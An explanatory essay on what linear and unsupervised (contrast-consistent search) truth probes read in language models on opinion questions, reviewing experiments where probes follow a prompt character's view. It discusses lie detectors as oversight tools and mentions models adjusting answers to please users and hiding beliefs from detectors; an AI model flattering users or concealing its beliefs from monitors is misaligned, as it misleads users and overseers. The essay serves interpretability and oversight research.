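# Whose View an Internal Probe Reads on Opinion Questions: the Model's, a Persona's, the Consensus or the User's

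## Probes, opinion questions and four views a reading could follow

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a language model's internal activations, often to find out whether the model treats a statement as true. Probes can do this well on simple facts. On questions without an agreed answer, such as whether abortion is wrong or which of two research methods is more promising, it is much less clear what a probe's score follows. It may follow the answer the model would normally give, the view of a character the model is playing, the opinion the model associates with most people, or the answer the user seems to hope for. Researchers usually train truth probes on simple facts, where these four nearly always coincide.

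### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a list of numbers, which the layer updates using the surrounding text. These numbers are the model's activations, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

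Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for networks that classify images. They fitted a linear classifier to predict some property from the activations at one layer. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because a probe takes a measurement without changing the network. A probe measures whether information about the property is present at that point in a form that a weighted sum of the activations can pick up. A good result does not establish that the network uses the information.

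To build a truth probe, a researcher first needs statements with labels. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, had an OpenAI model write 9,192 of them from Wikipedia articles, in pairs that differ by a few words: *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film in one version and a romantic comedy in the other. The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the activations x₁, x₂, … at one chosen layer and one chosen token. The last step is to fit a weight w for each number, plus a constant b, so that the score

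p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1. With only three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) and a constant of −0.2, the sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 2, and the score is about 0.88. That number expresses how strongly the activations resemble those of the statements with the label "true" in training.

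The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression, which minimises the penalty −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] summed over all training statements, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) also tests a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as the weights. This worked about as well on the paper's larger models.

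The token at which a probe reads activations can affect what it picks up. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs by experiment. They took a prompt containing the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and token at a time, and checked which swaps pushed the model towards the answer "TRUE". Swaps at the end of the sentence had a strong effect, so they read activations at the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

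All of this training is supervised, because a person supplies the labels. Unsupervised training uses no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method for cases where people cannot reliably judge the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives the model contrast pairs, which are the same question completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". It then looks for probe weights that give the two completions opposite, confident scores. They still limited the method to questions with "a well-defined answer".

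Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in four of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher. The measure works for any method that produces a score. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported an average AUROC of 0.82 for asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not, and 0.88 for its best lie detection technique.

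AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements. If every true statement scores 0.9 and every false one 0.8, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although a cut-off at 0.5 would label them all true. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to interpret a single claim's score. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that chat formatting shifts the overall level of a probe's scores, so they reported differences between scores. A score of 0.7 on one disputed claim means little without the opposite claim's score in the same format.

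### What makes a question an opinion question

An opinion question is one that informed people disagree on and that has no agreed answer key. There are at least three kinds, and each causes trouble for a different reason.

Value questions are about what is good, right or acceptable. Kozlowski and colleagues used 300 first-person actions on topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. It isn't clear that a truth probe should apply to these questions. They trained a separate probe on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick and lying about being sick.

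A disputed factual question has a right answer, at least in principle, but the parties do not accept the same evidence for it. The same researchers collected 360 statements on election integrity, climate change, COVID-19 and similar topics. Their set is broader than the definition above because a statement only has to be publicly controversial to be included. Informed people disagree about what many policies will achieve, but they do not seriously disagree about whether the climate is changing.

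Judgments of promise or quality, such as "method A is more promising than method B", combine a forecast with a standard of worth. Later results may show whether the forecast was right, but they won't settle whether a method that produced one deep result and nothing usable was the better choice.

People who build truth probes mostly keep opinion questions out of the training data because they want clean labels. Marks and Tegmark exclude insincere expressions of opinion ("I like that plan") from their notion of truth. They also kept only the claims in one existing collection that the human labellers had agreed on. Kozlowski and colleagues used a language model to screen out articles on controversial subjects before writing their training statements. Nearly everybody gives the same answer on the claims that remain.

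### Four views

The first view a probe's score could follow is the model's default belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a stance that the default assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The default assistant is the persona a chat model shows when nobody requests another role. The paper checked consistency by sampling five answers to each question under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt. It also excluded every question on which the assistant got the facts wrong, which can't be done for opinion questions because they have no answer key. Repeated sampling still works for them. An assistant that prefers method A in all five answers has a default belief about A, while one that splits three to two has no default belief for the score to match. The definition leaves open whether such a stance should count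 as the model's own view.

A score could also follow somebody else in the prompt, either a persona or a described character. A persona is a character the model speaks as. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play Darwin, among others, and tested claims that he would have accepted but that we now know are false, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. A described character is somebody whose opinion the prompt mentions while the model still speaks as itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added the line "Alice thinks it is positive" to a film review and then asked what the model thought. If a probe follows Darwin, one explanation is that the model has temporarily taken on his outlook. That explanation is much less natural for Alice, whose opinion is just another piece of information in the text.

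Even a persona can say something different from what it believes. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts in which the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not voice it. A probe that follows the persona's view should score 13 as true in this example, although the prompt never tells the model to say 13.

Perceived consensus is what the model represents most people, or most experts, as believing. The two groups can differ, for example on the safety of nuclear power, so perceived consensus is two candidates. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot rule out either candidate. They did not try to separate true statements from widely believed ones or from ones that educated people believe.

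The last candidate is the user-expected answer, which is the answer the model infers that the user wants or expects. It is well established that models adjust their output to the user. For example, Marks and Tegmark cite work by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which assistants gave more false answers after reading the biography of a less educated user. Whether what a truth probe reads in the activations also changes with the user is a separate question.

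A probe's score may also follow something that is nobody's view. Sturgeon and colleagues allow that their probes may track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. Von Klinski and colleagues add that a probe may track whether an answer complies with the prompt's instructions.

### Where the views agree and where they part

Suppose a system prompt asks a model to play an engineer who distrusts short working weeks, dislikes zoos and backs method A. The user has made clear that they want to hear "no" to all three disputed claims below. The entries are invented.

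| Claim | Default belief | Persona | Perceived consensus | User-expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | true | true | true |
| Seven is larger than nine | false | false | false | false |
| A four-day week raises output per hour | true | false | true | false |
| Keeping animals in zoos is wrong | true | true | false | false |
| Method A is more promising than method B | false | true | true | false |

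(If the prompt merely mentioned the engineer, the second column of views would belong to a described character, and the rest would stand.)

Logistic regression fits a probe's weights to the activations and their labels. If the training set is the first two rows and thousands like them, the labels are the same in every column, so a researcher trying to capture default belief would end up with the same weights as one trying to capture consensus. Those weights probably pick up whatever separates the two groups of activations most easily, but high accuracy on easy facts is no evidence about which column that is. On the four-day week, the probe will score high if it learned default belief or consensus, and low if it learned the persona's view or the user-expected answer.

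One disputed claim isn't enough to identify which of the four views a probe reads, because two possible answers can split the views into at most two groups. A high score on the four-day week fits default belief and consensus equally well, and the claim about zoos is needed to separate them. With enough disputed claims, a researcher could compute the AUROC four times, once with each column as the answer key, and see which fits best. The researcher would have to know what the columns contain, which is easy for a persona whose opinions are in the prompt and harder for what the model represents as the consensus.

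The same approach has worked for separating truth from probability. Marks and Tegmark worried that their probes might be detecting probable text instead of true text, so they included sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France", where the most probable ending makes the statement false. In the largest model they used, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 across the plain city statements and at −0.63 across the negated ones. Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some of the sets where truth and probability diverged. This is good evidence that the two are distinct inside the model. Marks and Tegmark had no comparable set of true statements that educated people reject.

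A disagreement like the one in the table's lower rows has also appeared in a real experiment. Kozlowski and colleagues trained their probes only on uncontroversial statements, with no persona. When the model then played an American liberal or conservative, the probes stayed largely accurate on ordinary statements but gave politically slanted scores on controversial ones.

When a model's stated opinion doesn't match a probe's reading of its internal state, the meaning of the mismatch depends on which view the probe follows. Say the model tells a user that method A is the more promising one, and the probe gives that claim a low score. If the probe follows default belief, the model has told this user something other than what it normally says, which deserves a closer look. If it follows perceived consensus, the model has openly taken a minority position. If it follows the user-expected answer,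 the model has told the user something unwelcome, which is evidence of candour. A match can mislead too, because with a probe that follows the user-expected answer, every flattering reply would score high and look sincere. Probes also have problems that aren't specific to opinion questions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that two early probing methods failed to generalise in very basic ways, and argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested newer detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs that could be verified independently. The probes did much worse on these than on models prompted to lie, and the paper concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". Those tests had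 a verified belief to compare the score with, but on an opinion question the researcher has to establish one first.

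## Why contrast-consistent search cannot tell one view from another

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the best-known method for training a probe without labels, which seems to suit it to opinion questions because they have no answer key. CCS looks for confident, opposite scores on opposite answers to a question. Anybody with definite opinions accepts one answer and rejects the opposite one, so these scores fit a persona's view as well as they fit the model's default belief.

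### How CCS trains a probe

Burns and colleagues first turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two answers are "positive" and "negative". The method only needs two answers that exclude each other, so a researcher could also use a question like "Is method A more promising than method B?"

The next step is to run both halves of each pair through the model and record the activations at the last token. The halves differ in two obvious ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues want the second difference without the first. They therefore average the activations of all the "Yes" halves and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same separately for the "No" halves. (They also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

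Suppose a single activation has the values 6, 6, 4, 4 on the "Yes" halves of four questions and 0, 0, 2, 2 on the "No" halves. The averages are 5 and 1. Subtracting each average from its own half leaves 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, −1, 1, 1. This removes the general gap between "Yes" and "No", but the values still separate the first two questions from the last two. "Yes" may be the correct answer to the first two, or it may be the answer that some character in the prompt would give.

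The probe has the same form as a supervised one. Call its score for the "Yes" half p⁺ and its score for the "No" half p⁻. Training looks for weights that make the sum of two penalties small:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min{p⁺, p⁻}²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. A probe that scored everything 0.5 would meet that condition without distinguishing a statement from its denial, so the confidence penalty squares the smaller score, which pushes it towards 0. Both penalties are needed, because a probe that scored everything 0 would have a confidence penalty of zero.

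| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The loss is the average of these totals over all pairs. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss.

Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". They may differ a little, so the final prediction is their average, p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]. In the third row of the table, this is ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. A value above 0.5 counts as "yes".

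### Why this was supposed to find knowledge

CCS relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its denial is false. Burns and colleagues thought that few other features inside a language model would behave like that. The topic of a question, for example, is the same in a statement and its denial. They therefore expected a search for something that reverses between the two to find the model's knowledge. They wanted a method that did not depend on the model's output, because a model that learned to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one that learned to please human raters may produce errors that the raters can't detect.

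Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. A CCS probe trained on one task usually worked on others as well. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before the question (for instance, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon). The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, a series of correct answers had much the same effect on the model, so it is unclear whether the model was imitating falsehoods and whether CCS was reading knowledge that the model's answers contradicted.

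These accuracies don't help much with opinion questions, because each measures how often the probe matches an agreed label. Success across tasks is decent evidence that the probe isn't reading a feature peculiar to one dataset, but it is no evidence against perceived consensus, which would carry over from film reviews to general knowledge as easily as truth would. Burns and colleagues listed questions without clear-cut answers as future work.

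### The two theorems

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Their first theorem covers any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as "the correct answer is yes", "a socialist would say yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". For any such rule, a probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) for every question q has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction equals h(q).

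The proof consists of substituting these scores into the definitions, writing h for h(q):

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

p̃ = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, because a sigmoid only approaches them. The second theorem deals with this. Take any probe p, and let f(q) be its yes-or-no answer to each question. Take any other set of answers g(q). Then there is a probe p′ that gives the answers g and has exactly the same loss as p. To construct it, leave both scores alone wherever f and g agree, and replace each score by 1 minus itself wherever they disagree. Farquhar and colleagues write this as

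p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a.

The term in square brackets is 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they don't, and p ⊕ 1 equals 1 − p.

Flipping both scores leaves the consistency term unchanged because it turns p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) into its negative, which has the same square. The confidence penalty can change in its original form, because it is low only when a score is near 0, not when one is near 1. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.3) has a penalty of 0.09, while the flipped pair (0.1, 0.7) has one of 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an accident of the formula and instead take the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, four numbers that flipping only reorders. The first theorem holds for both versions of the loss, and the second only for the corrected one.

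The theorems prove that the unwanted probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that training may never find them and that a linear probe may be unable to express them. A weighted sum of activations can't indicate whether a question has an even number of letters, for example, unless the activations carry that information in a suitable form. Which probe training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure, and nobody has a good argument that these favour a probe for knowledge.

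I doubt that restricting probes to linear ones offers much protection on a small set of opinion questions. Three hundred disputed claims give 600 halves of contrast pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each token. With that many adjustable weights, a linear probe can usually fit almost any assignment of yes and no answers to the training claims. A researcher can test the probe on new claims, where a meaningless assignment should fail. A persona's outlook would probably pass this test, because it extends systematically to new claims.

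CCS does exclude views that answer "yes" to everything in the training set, but for a reason unrelated to truth. After normalisation, the weighted sum has the same average over the "Yes" halves as over the "No" halves, so no probe can score all the "Yes" halves high and all the "No" halves low. Views that answer "yes" to nearly everything are probably harder to find too. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues used only training sets with equal numbers of each label, and shows that CCS can do worse without that balance.

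Balancing an opinion set is awkward because a set that is balanced for one view may not be balanced for another. If the default assistant agrees with 90% of the claims and a persona agrees with half of them, normalisation removes more of the assistant's view than of the persona's. A researcher can reduce the problem by writing half of the claims in the negative, but has to know roughly what each view is to do this well.

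### Four reviews, two probes and one loss

Suppose the first two of four film reviews are positive and the last two are negative. A character in the prompt has opinions that match the correct answers on two of the four. Probe A follows the correct answers and probe B follows the character. Each probe gives 0.98 to the answer it selects in each contrast pair and 0.02 to the other.

| Review | Correct answer (1 = positive) | Character's opinion | Probe A: p⁺, p⁻ | Probe B: p⁺, p⁻ |
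|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 |

In every row the two scores add up to 1, so the consistency penalty is 0. The smaller score is always 0.02, so the confidence penalty is 0.0004 per row. Over four reviews the total is 0.0016 for both probes (or 0.0004 if we average, as Burns and colleagues do). Yet probe A is 100% accurate and probe B is 50% accurate.

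The loss depends only on the scores, not on the second and third columns. With film reviews, a researcher can look up the correct answers afterwards and discard probe B. If four disputed claims replace the reviews, the default assistant's views replace the correct answers, and a persona replaces the character, the arithmetic is the same, but the researcher has no correct answers to look up.

### Which end of the direction means "true"

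CCS has a further ambiguity even when it finds the right feature, because training finds a direction in the activations but does not establish which end of it means "true". If we reverse the sign of every weight and of the constant, each score p becomes 1 − p. Probe A's outputs for the four reviews are then 0, 0, 1, 1, and its loss is still 0.0016.

Burns and colleagues settled this with labels. They computed the test set accuracy under both readings and reported the higher one, so the reported figure can't fall below 50%. Farquhar and colleagues did the same. Researchers can't do this for an opinion question because they have no labels to compute accuracy from.

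A reversed probe would also be harder to notice on opinion questions. A probe that scores "Paris is in France" as false and "seven is larger than nine" as true is obviously reversed. But on issues that divide two political camps, reversing one camp's answers gives something close to the other's, so a reversed probe would look like a sensible reading of somebody else's opinions.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a way to find the probe's sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements at opposite ends. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The end where the probe puts this joint statement is then the false end. This seems sound if the model handles "and" properly. However, the engineer who thinks animals belong in zoos and that method A is the better one will also reject "keeping animals in zoos is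 wrong and method A is more promising". The method can separate a view from its opposite no matter who holds the view, so it can't show whose view the probe reads.

A more practical option is to set the sign using easy facts. The researcher runs "Is Paris in France?" through the finished probe and picks the sign that makes the output mean "yes". This requires labels only where they are easy to get, but it assumes that the probe responds to questions about Paris and about zoos in the same way. A probe that had picked up a purely political feature might give the Paris question a score near 0.5, which would leave the sign to chance. Even if the assumption holds, all four views give the same answer about Paris, so the check does not identify whose view the probe follows.

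### Are there only a few candidates?

Collin Burns, one of the method's inventors, has a reply to this line of criticism that Farquhar and colleagues discuss. He suggests that only a few features may behave like truth. If so, a researcher could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Language models can represent a very large number of features, and features that represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe are useful for predicting text from the internet. They also cite Huben (2022), who suggested that a model's ability to role-play could give it many truth-like features for CCS to find.

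Farquhar and colleagues report that Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, constructed several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. This is some evidence that the method does not converge on one special direction. It is weaker evidence that the model contains many separate sets of beliefs, since probes that all score well against the same labels must largely agree on those questions. Neither side has counted a model's truth-like features, so how many there are is still an open question.

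I don't think the answer matters as much for opinion questions as it does for facts. Even if the list contained only four features, one for each of the views in the first section, the researcher would still need a way to recognise the model's own. The obvious way is to ask the default assistant for its opinion on several disputed claims and keep the feature that best matches its answers. That may be reasonable when the assistant has no incentive to lie, but it relies on the model's output, which CCS was meant to avoid.

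Burns and colleagues propose another way to shorten the list, which is to add constraints beyond consistency between a statement and its denial. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail because other people's beliefs are consistent too. A model that can simulate a careful thinker will represent beliefs that pass any consistency test its own beliefs would pass.

Perceived consensus may be a partial exception, because majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose one voter accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Two of the three accept P and two accept Q, but only one accepts "P and Q". A constraint on joint statements could therefore rule out a feature that tracks majority opinion, at least on some sets of questions. It would not rule out a feature that tracks a coherent persona, and it might rule out one that tracks the default assistant, whose opinions need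 not be more coherent than a majority's.

### What the consistency term adds

The contrast pairs seem to explain much of why CCS did as well as it did, even though its loss allows so many probes. Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method on the same pairs. They subtracted the normalised activations of the "No" half from those of the "Yes" half and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Questions on one side of zero along that direction count as "yes" and those on the other side as "no". This method has no consistency or confidence penalty, yet it reached an average accuracy of 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

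Burns and colleagues welcomed the small gap because it suggested that truth is a salient feature, accounting for much of the variation in the activations. Emmons (2023), cited by Farquhar and colleagues, concluded, however, that most of the method's performance comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not be very important. Farquhar and colleagues then compared CCS and PCA question by question and found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than unrelated methods of the same accuracy would have.

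Two later papers also suggest that CCS does not depend much on its particular loss. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, trained a probe with a different loss function and, at one setting, got weights very similar to those of CCS. At a better setting, their probe seemed slightly more accurate, though they call this result tentative. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix problem with an exact solution, and found similar performance. PCA is also an eigenproblem. Eigenproblems generally have several solutions, so this version might help with Burns's plan to list the candidates, but it would not identify whose view each one represents.

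The four reviews can illustrate why CCS and PCA tend to agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the difference between the two halves is 3 or −3 along a direction for the correct answer, and 5 or −5 along a separate direction for the character's opinion. The variance is 9 along the first direction and 25 along the second, so PCA picks the direction for the character's opinion.

For CCS, suppose the two halves lie at equal distances on either side of zero, 1.5 for the correct answer and 2.5 for the character. A probe with a weight of 1 on the character's direction gives scores of about 0.92 and 0.08, with a loss of about 0.006 per review. The same weight on the direction for the correct answer gives about 0.82 and 0.18, with a loss of about 0.033. Larger weights would bring both losses close to zero, as the theorems lead us to expect. But for weights of the same size, the character's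 direction has the lower loss, and training starts from small weights. CCS will therefore probably find the character first, although a different random start can change the outcome.

On this account, the view an unsupervised probe reads on an opinion question depends heavily on what the prompt makes salient. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a character's opinion to the prompt.

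## Experiments in which unsupervised probes followed a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues experimented on three models. Chinchilla-70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. T5-11B has 11 billion, and Burns and colleagues had also used it. T5-FLAN-XXL is T5-11B with further training in following instructions. All three date from 2022 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to current models.

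Each experiment compared a default prompt with an altered one. The unsupervised methods were CCS, PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves of contrast pairs into two clusters. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 results, so readers can see when CCS probes trained on the same data followed different features.

### Banana and Shed

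In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a feature that reflects no one's opinion. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by their last word. The CCS probes split into two groups, and many of them told "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

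This is surprising, because both halves of a contrast pair end with the same random word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose an activation is high when exactly one of the words "positive" and "Banana" is in the prompt. On a banana question, the "positive" half contains both words, so the activation is low, and the "negative" half contains only "Banana", so it is high. On a shed question, the "positive" half contains only "positive", so the activation is high, and the "negative" half contains neither word, so it is low. The activation always takes opposite values on the two halves, which is what CCS looks for, and the random word determines which half is high. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence from Sam Marks that models do represent combinations like this, even for unrelated features.

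The effect depended on the data and the model. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still did well, because the right answer was more salient than the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected, although some of its CCS probes followed the random word.

### Alice's opinion of a film review

In the second experiment, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Finally, it asked "What do you think?", and the contrast pair completed the sentence "I think it is".

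On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. CCS no longer split into two groups, and the problem appeared at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined. The activations still contained the sentiment, since they formed large groups by Alice's opinion and, within those, smaller groups by the review's sentiment.

A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to make probes follow it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion, using five mentions in their main test of that model. Even then, only some of its CCS probes followed Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made the model more robust, which is plausible because T5-11B is the same model without that training. If so, a single mention of someone's opinion may have less effect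 on probes in current chat models.

The experiment does not establish that the probes detected what Alice believes. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one at the end of the prompt. The words match in the "positive" half when Alice thinks the review is positive, and in the "negative" half when she thinks it is negative. On every review in the experiment, a probe for matching words would therefore give the same answers as a probe for Alice's opinion. Word matching is the same kind of combination that Laurito and colleagues use to explain the banana result, where there was no opinion to detect.

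A researcher could decide between the two explanations by training a probe on the original sentences and testing it on sentences where Alice's opinion and the matching word indicate different answers.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Prediction of a probe for Alice's opinion | Prediction of a probe for matching words |
|---|---|---|
| Alice thinks it is positive | positive | positive |
| Alice thinks it is negative | negative | negative |
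| Alice denies that it is negative | positive | negative |
| Alice denies that it is positive | negative | positive |
| The word "positive" has eight letters | unaffected by the sentence | positive |

The first two rows set which end of the probe means "positive". On the next two rows, a probe for Alice's opinion should still predict her opinion, while a probe for matching words should be wrong nearly every time. An accuracy near 50% would suggest the probe had learned something that doesn't carry over to denials. The last row checks whether the word has an effect when nobody holds the opinion.

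Even a probe that passed this test might be following the perceived consensus rather than Alice's opinion. The prompt describes her as an expert with whom everybody agrees, so her opinion is also the perceived consensus among experts and people in general. Changing the introduction to "nobody agrees with her" would separate her opinion from that consensus.

A probe that follows Alice's opinion may still be tracking the assistant's own view, because an expert's opinion is evidence. Alice's opinion adds little evidence about a film review, since the assistant can read the review itself. But if a prompt mentions that a respected researcher prefers method A, the default assistant may come to favour A too, and a probe that moves towards A could be following that revised view. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the assistant for its own opinion under the same prompt.

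### Alice the anti-capitalist

The third experiment avoided the problem of matching words by leaving Alice's answer unstated. The task was to choose which of two topics, labelled choice 1 and choice 2, fits a short text. In the default prompt, Alice answers three example questions correctly. In the altered prompt, she answers wrongly whenever the topic is "company", with the explanation that she dislikes capitalism. A new question follows, and Alice gives one answer in one half of the contrast pair and the other answer in the other half. Half of the new texts were about companies and half about the other thirteen topics in the collection.

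Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer on the company texts. CCS did relatively well on the other topics, so these probes had not simply failed. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which end of each probe meant "correct". If they had included the company texts, they might have reversed some of the probes and hidden the effect. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on the company texts, although the activations formed separate clusters for companies and other topics.

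Alice does not think that a drinks company is an album. According to the prompt, she gives that answer to avoid saying "company". The probes that got the company texts wrong were therefore following what Alice would say, even though she believed the correct answer. The result is often described as a probe following Alice's opinion, but it is better evidence that a probe can follow an expected statement than that it can follow a character's belief.

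The result has also been hard to reproduce. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate under both prompts, while those on T5-11B seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the effect on three smaller models. On the open model Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on company texts, and none consistently predicted Alice's answer.

The models' own answers did follow Alice. When Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to choose the topic itself, the altered prompt reduced its accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97% to 17%. So Mistral's output followed the character while the probes mostly followed the correct answer, which is what the inventors of CCS hoped for. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference from Chinchilla, because Alice's attitude was not a salient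 feature in Mistral's activations. If they are right, probes on larger models would be more likely to follow a character whose attitude the prompt only implies. Comparing models of different sizes within one family would test this.

### Professor Smith

In the last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts without adding an opinion to any of them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The default prompt was a question about whether an answer was true or false. The "professor" prompt began with a description of a Professor Smith, who had instructions to read each question literally, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless certain. The "literal" prompt included the same instructions without the professor.

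On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge shouldn't depend on such details of the prompt. But accuracy also improved without the professor, so the experiment is not evidence that the probes followed his view. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models.

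Laurito and colleagues found many ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA, and their results on it varied too much to interpret. They repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another collection of true and false claims.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

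The first row suggests that information about the correct answer was equally easy to extract under all three prompts. The wording seems to have changed how salient that information was, which affected only the methods that don't use labels. The model's own accuracy was lowest with the professor, so the wording did not improve its answers. On an opinion question, a similarly small change to the prompt could make a probe follow a different view.

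### A professor's answer and a politician's side

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for distractions more realistic than adding the word "Banana" to the data. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training and so has no default assistant. Their tests can therefore show whether a method finds the correct answer, but not whether it finds a default belief.

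One test used school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the method had to pick out the correct one. In the altered version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when Canavan and colleagues instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. They think the professor's answer had the largest effect because it was the most salient of the three features.

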